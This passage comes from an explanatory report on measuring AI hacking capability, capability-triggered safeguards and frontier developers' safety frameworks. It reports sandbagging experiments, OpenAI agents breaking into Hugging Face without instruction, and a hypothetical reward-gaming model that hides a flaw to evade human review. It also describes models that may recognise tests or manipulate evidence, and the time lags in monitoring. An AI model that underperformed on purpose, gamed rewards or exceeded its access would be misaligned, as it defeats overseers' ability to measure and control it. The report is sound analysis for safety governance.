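Poor instructions can hide an ability, as they did in Kojima and colleagues' arithmetic test. Missing tools can also hide it, as can a low limit on tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute let models use up to 100 million tokens while attacking a practice network, and the best model was still making progress at that limit.

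Testers may also give up too early. A model that succeeds on 26% of attempts would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

Some tests, such as ExploitGym, include tasks that nobody can complete. If 65% of the tasks are possible, a model that scores 52% has solved four-fifths of what anyone could solve.

Safeguards have recently made capability harder to measure. Claude Fable 5 was the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with added safeguards that refused some requests or passed them to an older, weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5. On one programming test, every task went to the weaker model, so the score did not measure Fable 5's ability.

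A model can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2024 experiment, Apollo Research arranged for models to read that a high score on an arithmetic test would lead their developers to remove their arithmetic skills, and some models then did much worse on the test. Nobody knows how often models do this unprompted, and a tester who sees only the low score cannot tell sandbagging from inability.

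### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could beat "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. It gave access to large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, along with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could repair their systems first.

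Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and Carlini and colleagues gave figures for both. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Human experts reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports of new flaws and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. But Anthropic sends its most serious findings to reviewers first, so those 198 may not be typical of the thousands not yet checked.

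Outsiders could verify little of this, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and publishing them would have helped criminals. Anthropic instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its findings, which are short codes computed from the documents describing them. When Anthropic later releases a document, anyone can recompute its code and check that it matches the one published in April. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding then, but not that an older model would have missed it.

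The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, noted that Anthropic had made almost the same announcement about Opus 4.6, with "over 500" flaws instead of "thousands". He added that Mythos had scored 83.1% on a well-known security test, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6, and that such tests are often narrow. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted someone who thought the report "smells overhyped" because nobody outside could evaluate the model. Marcus himself added that AI can do harm without matching general human intelligence.

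Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 security tests, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics considered just as good, was about three months ahead.

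Epoch found two reasons for the sceptics' impression. First, some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The UK institute's results show a similar difference, with an earlier version breaking through its practice company network in 3 of 10 attempts and a later one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, part of that gap could be luck. Second, scores on many of the tests were already close to the maximum, which left little room for a better model to stand out.

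Underestimating an old model can also make a new one look like a bigger advance than it is. Epoch's notes on CyberGym, the test Newport cited, give Opus 4.6 a revised score of 74%, in line with a later Anthropic document. That revision narrows the gap between the two models from 16.5 points to about 9.

Epoch was much less sure about finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations were also spending far more on looking for flaws, so the number could have risen even if the tools were no better. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the head of curl's maintainers saw no evidence that it beat earlier tools. Epoch concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws but that its predecessors had been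 too. Its clearest advantages over them were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had made an alarmed video about the model, put himself at "50/50" on that question. Epoch's evidence allows a firmer answer if finding flaws is considered separately from exploiting them. Anthropic was right about exploitation, which concerned the company most, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). But the company's announcement gave great prominence to the thousands of flaws the model had found, which were weaker evidence of a leap.

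### The British test of December 2026

The practice network that Mythos Preview took over in April was an easy target. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a small company with weak defences, no active defenders and a 32-step route to full control, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. No earlier model had completed the route. The institute said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and began building harder tests.

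The hardest of these, Zero Energy, took five months to build and imitates a company doing sensitive research. It follows many standard security practices and has no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had taken control of their target in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

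The test conditions matter as much as the score. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists most of them, and the right-hand column below gives their likely effect.

| Condition | Likely effect, compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Overstates what ordinary customers could do with the public version |
| Automatic defences ran, but nobody was watching or responding | Makes success easier |
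| One standard Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent security updates | Makes success easier |
| A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended | Makes success easier |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear, since there were fewer ways in but also less to search |
| The models had no internet access and no human guidance | Makes success harder |
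| The institute did not try larger budgets or better supporting software | May understate the models' best performance |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right for this network, because twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%, and a perfect score cannot show how much harder a network the model could have compromised. But the result is not a floor for attacks on real companies, where alert staff might have cut off the model's access on the first day. It also doesn't measure how well the models break in from outside, because the setup error in effect gave them a foothold. The institute plans to test separately how the models perform from outside the network and from a foothold inside it.

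The best result still improved sharply, from 3 successes in 10 on a weak network in April to success in every completed run on a much stronger one within about seven months. The institute can't say exactly how much harder the second network is, so nobody can calculate a precise rate of progress from these results.

A second tester's challenges left the same model more room to improve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes attacks on real software and hardware, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human experts may be poor judges of what a model will find difficult.

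### Checks on the estimators

Some organisations that estimate AI capabilities, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, don't sell AI. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems, but the institute depends on developers for access to unreleased models with the safeguards off. Testers without that access may have the same difficulties as those who tried to measure Fable 5.

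Forecasts are most useful when people can check them later. The institute has published estimates of how quickly AI improves at hacking, based on the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes human experts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it changed the figure to 4.7 months, and later models beat even that projection. Over a year, the first rate would make the tasks about 2.8 times as long and the second about 5.9 times. Because the institute published its numbers, anyone can see that it underestimated the pace of improvement and by how much.

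Later evidence can also contradict Epoch's range of 3 to 13 months, whereas it is hard to say what would disprove Carlini and colleagues' description of Mythos Preview as a "watershed moment for security".

Recorded dissent is the remedy from Cold War intelligence least used in AI assessment. The American missile estimates of August 1960 recorded the services' disagreements, so readers can see which service came closest. AI developers usually publish a single agreed assessment of a new model, and disagreement comes from outsiders with less evidence. The curl maintainers, for instance, could judge Mythos Preview only by what it did with their own code. A dissenter may be further from the truth than the official estimate, as Team B was, but a written dissent can be checked against what is later learned. Recording dissent would take developers little effort.

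The comparison with the Cold War fails in one important way, because an error about an existing AI model can be short-lived if testers have access to the model. American analysts could not test-fire Soviet missiles, and the mistaken belief in a missile gap lasted about four years. By contrast, the British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November and published the results less than three weeks later. Epoch resolved much of the argument over Mythos Preview in two months.

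Direct testing is less help with next year's models. Nobody yet knows what they will be able to do, just as nobody knew what Soviet missile production would be five years ahead. The institute's forecasts of future models' abilities have been wrong even when every current model was available for testing.

### Which way the errors have gone

Forecasts of AI performance on hacking tests since 2025 have mostly been too low. The institute has repeatedly raised its forecasts, and an AI system broke through its hardest test network the first time the network was used. These errors are the opposite of the missile gap, which was an overestimate, and closer to the American underestimates of the 1960s.

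AI's ability to find software flaws was probably overstated. Mythos Preview's ability was real, but many readers took the number of flaws it found as a measure of how much better it was than older models, and Epoch could not confirm that. Britain's government has tried AI on its own public code. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) warns that a high test score does not necessarily mean a model will find and fix real flaws.

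There is too little evidence to tell whether estimates of AI's ability to attack well-defended companies are too high or too low. The break-ins of summer 2026 showed that models can get into some real systems, but none of the British tests has included defenders who fight back.

Developers have often claimed more about their models' general reasoning than evidence such as GPQA scores supported, even if later models can do what the developers claimed.

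AI capability is hardest to estimate for chemical and biological weapons. The institute tests models' knowledge and skills in both fields, but no responsible tester can let someone carry out a whole attack to see whether it works. These estimates will have to rely on partial tests for much longer than estimates of hacking, and an overestimate or underestimate could go unnoticed for years.

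## Capability triggers as a hedge across misuse, misalignment and accident

Estimates of what an AI model can do are often wrong, but they are usually available before anyone agrees on why a model did harm. Anthropic took until September 2026 to correct its July account of what had caused the Claude break-ins. Anthropic says METR's separate investigation has an initial term of eight weeks, which the two organisations can extend. A company that waited to establish the motive before isolating such models would have waited months, even though it knew in July that they could break into real systems.

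A capability trigger is a rule that makes a safeguard or legal duty start once a model reaches a stated level of ability, without waiting for proof of bad intent. The main argument for such rules is that the same ability can lead to harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. People who disagree about AI motives may therefore still agree on when to take precautions.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues made an early version of the argument in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They advise developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, "assuming misuse and/or misalignment". Developers can make this assumption without predicting that misuse or misalignment will happen.

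### The routes to harm

Misuse means that a user deliberately gets an AI system to do harm, against the developer's wishes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes misuse from misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, and from mistakes, where the system does not know it will cause harm. Mistakes are the clearest kind of accident.

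"Knowingly" has a very broad meaning here. A system counts as knowing something if the reason for its harmful output lies in the system or its training, even if it could not state that reason. A model that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral. A lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned because the bias is in the model, even if the model has no hostility or plan.

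Analysts used to divide AI risks into misuse and accidents, counting misalignment as an accident. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. They added structural risk, which comes from the incentives and pressures that a technology creates. A risk is structural if it would stay about the same even if any one person or system behaved differently. For example, some historians think Europe's railways helped cause the First World War, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

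### One ability, several routes

Finding software flaws helps people repair them. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes finding a critical flaw in six hours using two free AI models. The flaw was in an add-on that more than 40,000 websites use, and Otto reported it so that it could be repaired.

Criminals want the same ability. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first case the group had found of attackers with a working exploit, apparently developed with AI, for a previously unknown flaw. The flaw let an intruder who already had a valid password skip the second login check on a popular administration tool. The attackers planned to use the exploit on a mass scale, but Google warned the tool's maker and may have stopped them. Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized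 Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) reports that by November Google had seen spies and criminals using teams of AI agents to speed up break-ins. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations in seven areas, including hacking, that the company disrupted over eight months. These cases are reason to take misuse seriously even without a theory of AI motives.

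Misaligned systems can use the ability too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. A misaligned coding assistant could also plant flaws. Shah and colleagues imagine a model whose developers reward it whenever its code goes into use. It learns to get its code used instead of writing good code, and eventually hides a flaw that lets it publish code without human review.

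An accident could happen without an attacker or a misaligned agent. For example, a hospital might ask an agent to test its network for flaws, and the agent might crash a server because nobody told it that doctors were using that server.

Real events often combine routes. Anthropic's incidents involved both a configuration error and biased reasoning by the models. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) describes how work meant to protect websites ended up helping attackers. In October 2026, researchers were repairing a major flaw that AI had found in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, when details leaked and attempted attacks surged.

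The structural danger is that AI might create a security dilemma by helping attackers more than defenders. Zwetsloot and Dafoe warn that governments would then feel more pressure to break into one another's networks early and to escalate quickly in a crisis.

A rule that takes effect when a model can find and exploit serious flaws does not require anyone to sort these events correctly, as a rule covering only misuse or only misalignment would. OpenAI has a rule of this kind, and in September 2026 its Astra model reached the level the company calls "Critical", according to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*.

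### Adding up the risks

To illustrate the hedge with invented figures, suppose that once a model can find serious flaws, the yearly chance of a disaster is 2% from misuse, 1% from misalignment and 3% from accidents. If these risks are independent, the chance of a year with no disaster is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97, or about 94.1%, so the chance of at least one is about 5.9%.

A critic who thinks misalignment is impossible would set that risk to zero and get a total of about 4.9%. Someone much more worried about AI motives might put it at 10% and get about 14.4%. In the earlier arming example, preparing was worthwhile above a 2.5% chance of attack. If a package of safeguards had the same cost and cut the losses from every route by the same proportion, both should want it.

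Their agreement on the safeguards depends on the risks that neither side disputes. Shah and colleagues would probably reject the 3% figure for accidents, because they think ordinary safety engineering makes severe harm much less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. If the accident risk were only 0.3%, the total would be about 3.3% with misalignment and 2.3% without it. The critic would then have no reason to accept the safeguards, and the two sides would have to settle their argument about motives.

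The misuse figure also depends on intentions, though these are people's intentions. Someone who thinks few criminals or governments would use AI to cause a disaster will want a lower figure.

People who think AI is overhyped have a different reason to accept a trigger. The Federation of American Scientists calls theirs the "mirage" view, and contrasts it with the views that AI is a powerful but normal technology and that it may become an autonomous power. If the mirage view is right, models will never reach a high threshold, so the safeguards will never start. Sceptics would still have to pay for the tests, and they would lose more if a faulty test set off the trigger.

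Capability triggers also help with the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. A trigger lets them design safeguards early and postpone most of the burden until the capability appears.

### One trigger, several safeguards

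Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats a dangerous ability as a hazard, a potential source of harm that may never cause any. But the measures Chin recommends depend on whether the harm is intentional. For example, Chin recommends checking customers' identities for intentional harm and investigating the causes of failures for unintentional harm. Shah and colleagues likewise group risks partly by who has bad intent, because the remedies differ. Motives therefore matter again once a model crosses the threshold and someone has to choose the safeguards.

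Suppose a developer installs a filter that blocks harmful requests and cuts misuse by 80%. The misuse risk falls from 2% to 0.4%, but the combined risk falls only from 5.9% to about 4.4%, because the filter doesn't reduce the risk from misaligned agents or accidents. The table compares the filter with other safeguards, each of which cuts the risk from its own route by 80%.

| Safeguard | Combined risk | Combined risk if misalignment is impossible |
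|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| Filter against misuse | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Monitoring for misalignment | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| Staged testing against accidents | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| All of these | 1.2% | 1.0% |

If a disaster costs 1,000, someone who puts the misalignment risk at 1% should be willing to pay up to about 8 a year for the monitoring. The critic should pay nothing for it, even though the two agreed on when to act.

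Filtering out misuse also requires judging what users intend, since attackers and defenders may ask for the same thing. One hacking group was caught by Google telling Google's Gemini model to act as a security expert while the group looked for flaws in routers. A filter strict enough to stop every such request might also have stopped Otto.

People who disagree about motives can most easily agree on safeguards that cover several routes to harm. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to protect their systems against outsiders, their own staff and the model itself. Good security for a model's weights stops thieves from taking the model and removing its filters, and may also stop a misaligned model from copying itself elsewhere. Effective isolation would have prevented the Claude break-ins, whether Anthropic's first or second explanation was right.

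Crossing a threshold also doesn't determine how much to spend. In the example, the misuse filter prevents an average loss of about 15 a year. If it cost 20, it would not be worth buying on its own, even though the combined risk is more than twice the 2.5% threshold. That threshold applies to a package that reduces the losses from every route.

Evidence of actual harm can help us decide how much to hedge. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by July 2026 attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws that AI had discovered. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck concluded that AI was, for now, helping people who study flaws more than people who exploit them. That is a reason to spend more on repairing flaws quickly and less on restricting access to the models that find them. But the figure may be too reassuring, because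 a single flaw in widely used software can do great damage and criminals do not disclose when AI found the flaw they used. Google had to infer this from clues in the attackers' code, such as tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score.

### Harms below the threshold

Some accidents happen because a system is not capable enough. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, warned that fragile machine learning could fail unpredictably in cars, hospitals and power plants. Shah and colleagues say that mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so one of the main remedies is to make systems more capable. A trigger set at a high level of capability takes effect too late for these accidents, which may be most common in systems far below that level. Rules for high-risk uses are better suited to preventing such accidents.

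Even a capable system can be dangerous if people are under pressure to cut corners. Early in 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They were trying to impress a new chief executive and feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. Testing the car for hacking ability or weapons knowledge would not have revealed this danger.

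Slow harms from wide adoption may not cross any capability threshold either. Bengio and colleagues examine effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. Shah and colleagues mention that people could gradually lose control as AI systems take over more political and economic responsibilities. These harms depend heavily on how many people and institutions rely on AI. A model's test scores can be the same whether a million or a billion people consult it before they vote.

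Shevlane and colleagues leave structural risks out of their proposal because testing a model reveals little about harms that depend on the society around it. Governments could measure adoption instead, for example by tracking the share of hiring decisions that companies leave to AI, and start safeguards when that share reached a set level. They would first have to agree on how much reliance is too much, which they cannot determine by testing models.

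### Which risk people are paying for

A combined trigger can hide which risks the safeguards address. A voter who worries about criminals misusing AI might support a law because she has heard that the total risk is 5.9%, then find that most of the money goes to monitoring for misaligned AI. If the law sets a target only for the total risk, she also cannot tell whether it has reduced the risk she cares about.

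Regulators can meet this objection by using one test with a different threshold for each safeguard. Suppose testers ask a model to find 100 known flaws. The developer might have to screen its users if the model finds 20, and isolate the model from the internet if it finds 60. The threshold for misuse can be lower because a user can sometimes supply abilities that the model lacks, as Shevlane and colleagues note, while a misaligned agent may have to act without that help.

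In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) offer a way to publish the risk from each source along with the total. To learn where to add protection, nuclear engineers estimate the chance of each sequence of failures that could damage a reactor's core. In the AI version, assessors trace each path from an ability to a harm, record their evidence and assumptions, then combine the results in a report card. The voter could look up misuse separately and see how the law was affecting it.

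The method uses broad bands, such as factors of ten, because nobody has the data for precise probabilities. The 2%, 1% and 3% in the example would all fall between 1% and 10%. Three independent risks in that band give a total of about 3% to 27%. Even the lowest total is above 2.5%, so the assessors could recommend the full package of safeguards. But they could not tell 5.9% from 4.4%, so they could not show from the total alone that the misuse filter had helped.

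When safeguards against different threats depend on the same test, an error in that test can affect them all. If a model underperforms on purpose, or testers give it poor instructions, it could stay below every threshold, and neither the safeguards against criminals nor those against misalignment would start. A second test of a different kind would help, provided it isn't vulnerable to the same problem.

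## How AI developers tie safeguards to capability

Many AI developers have voluntarily adopted capability triggers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies of this kind, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The core of such a policy is an if-then commitment, in which the developer promises to apply particular safeguards or stop if a model becomes able to do some dangerous thing.

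### An if-then commitment, step by step

A developer first names a harm. One harm in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a catastrophic attack with a known type of chemical or biological weapon. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that harm much more likely. Anthropic's threshold for this harm is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. If tests show that a model reaches the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards it promised, such as filters on the model's answers and better protection against theft of its weights. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer withholds the model.

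The tests need a safety margin because they can miss abilities and because models improve between tests. Suppose testers score models from 0 to 100 and think a model becomes dangerous at 60. Their tests may understate ability by up to 10 points, and models gain up to 4 points a month. If they test every three months, a model could gain 12 points between tests, so safeguards should start at a score of 38 (60 − 10 − 12). The drawback is that if the test was accurate, a model that scores 38 gets safeguards at least five and a half months before they are needed.

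The margin is too small if progress speeds up. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise, and in November GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). This 49-point gain in three months is about four times what the example allows for. OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model could reach "High", the level at which it begins applying extra safeguards.

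### The Claude Opus 4 decision

Anthropic first applied its stronger biological-weapons safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company said it could not rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold for these safeguards, though it had not confirmed that it had. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model.

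Some of the evidence came from a trial described in Claude Opus 4's system card, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who could also use the model without its safeguards scored 63%. Drafting a plan is much easier than producing a working weapon, so the trial didn't prove that the model was dangerous, but the scores were too high to show that it was safe.

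Anthropic added filters that check conversations for help with such weapons, and new defences against theft of the model's weights. For example, it limited how fast data could leave the computers that hold them. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would need longer to copy them, giving security staff more time to notice. If Anthropic had required proof of danger before acting, it would have released the model with weaker protection while the testing went on.

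OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it rated ChatGPT Agent "High" for biological risk.

Safeguards can fail after a capability trigger puts them in place. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters and raised its past rating of the chemical and biological risk, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

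### Three frameworks compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025, now under revision | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Thresholds | Four, covering two kinds of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research | "High" and "Critical", for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels", plus "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas |
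| What follows | Safeguards that the company plans to apply whatever rivals do, and stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | Safety and security measures, some of which begin before a model reaches the level |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | The company, using its own judgement |

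Anthropic uses evidence about behaviour mainly for risks that come from the model itself. Its misalignment threshold depends on a model's abilities, how much people rely on it and what it can access. A model with unchanged weights could therefore cross the threshold if a company gave it more passwords. According to the policy, a developer may at first be able to argue that the model isn't capable enough for serious sabotage. As that becomes harder to show, the developer should add monitoring and restrictions, and provide evidence that the model lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage.

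Anthropic defines its threshold for automated research by both ability and effect. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, a year's progress is a factor of 9, and a year at double speed would be a factor of 81 (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the speed of progress, because progress also depends on computing power.

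OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds based only on capability, but OpenAI now also publishes a great deal about how its models behave. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 50 pages on alignment and on how easily people can monitor the model before its section on dangerous capabilities. In one test, testers gave the model a difficult hacking problem and a planted opportunity to cheat, then checked whether it declined to cheat.

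Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning tests, then a broader assessment that ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the 2026 version merged misalignment and machine-learning research into a single area of risk. This makes sense because a model that does much of a company's research has unusually good opportunities to tamper with it.

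### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal.

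Before reaching a final conclusion, OpenAI isolated Astra's test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the threshold, making it the first the company had rated Critical. The "cannot rule out" rule therefore triggered the controls 25 days earlier than a rule requiring a firm finding would have. Britain's AI Security Institute later said its December test supported the rating.

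Although Astra received the highest rating, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced its general release on 3 September, with stronger protections against harmful hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted its limits on Astra would also stop some legitimate work by businesses and agencies repairing their own systems.

The break-in at Hugging Face that July exposed a weakness in the framework. The framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. OpenAI had never given a model that rating before Astra, so the requirement did not cover the models that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says its retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but the agents were running in an internal test with some of the usual safeguards off.

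OpenAI has since changed its practice. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, so training depended on behaviour as well as ability. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated only High.

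The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system detected a problem. A pause at that point could interrupt a long attack like those in the British test, but it would come too late to stop an agent from deleting files. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

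### Why proof of inability runs out

Failing a test shows that a model is unable to cause a harm only if the test is easier than causing the harm. A model that cannot write a short working program cannot take over a bank's network, so developers could release early models without much argument. But once a model passes every easy test, testers need harder tasks to find its limits. Harder tasks take time to build, and the next model may pass them too.

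METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's ability. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not set a limit from the tasks alone. It still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success, and because Anthropic had shared a little evidence that progress was on trend. This judgement is reasonable, but it is much weaker evidence of a limit than the model failing the tasks would have been. Anthropic's own best task-based tests of research ability have also reached their ceiling, according to the same commentary that described the gap in its filters.

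A developer that can't show that its model is incapable of harm can argue instead that safeguards would stop the model or its users from doing harm, or that the model is unlikely to try. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines all three arguments. On misalignment, it first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. It then argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, citing experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. Finally, it argues that the company's safeguards would probably catch much of what remained.

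Two safety cases can imply the same risk today and very different risks a year later. In this invented example, harm occurs only if a model can cause it, tries to, and gets past the safeguards.

| | Case that relies on inability | Case that relies on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is able to cause the harm | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that an able model would try | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that the safeguards would fail | 50% | 25% |
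| Risk today | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Risk once a model is certainly able | 25% | 2.5% |

In the left-hand case, only the model's limited capability kept the risk low, so a more capable model increases the risk fifty-fold. A developer that wants to keep making its models more capable therefore has to improve the other two rows before it loses the protection of the first.

### METR's October review

METR's assessment suggests that Anthropic was closer to the left-hand column. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, though only as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently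 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic also could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

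*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating to "low". In the later report, Anthropic concedes that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often. The report also includes a review, written by Claude, of the risk assessment. That review deserves little weight as independent evidence. Anthropic warns in its own policy that capable AI systems could manipulate the evidence that developers use to judge them.

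### Vague thresholds and self-assessment

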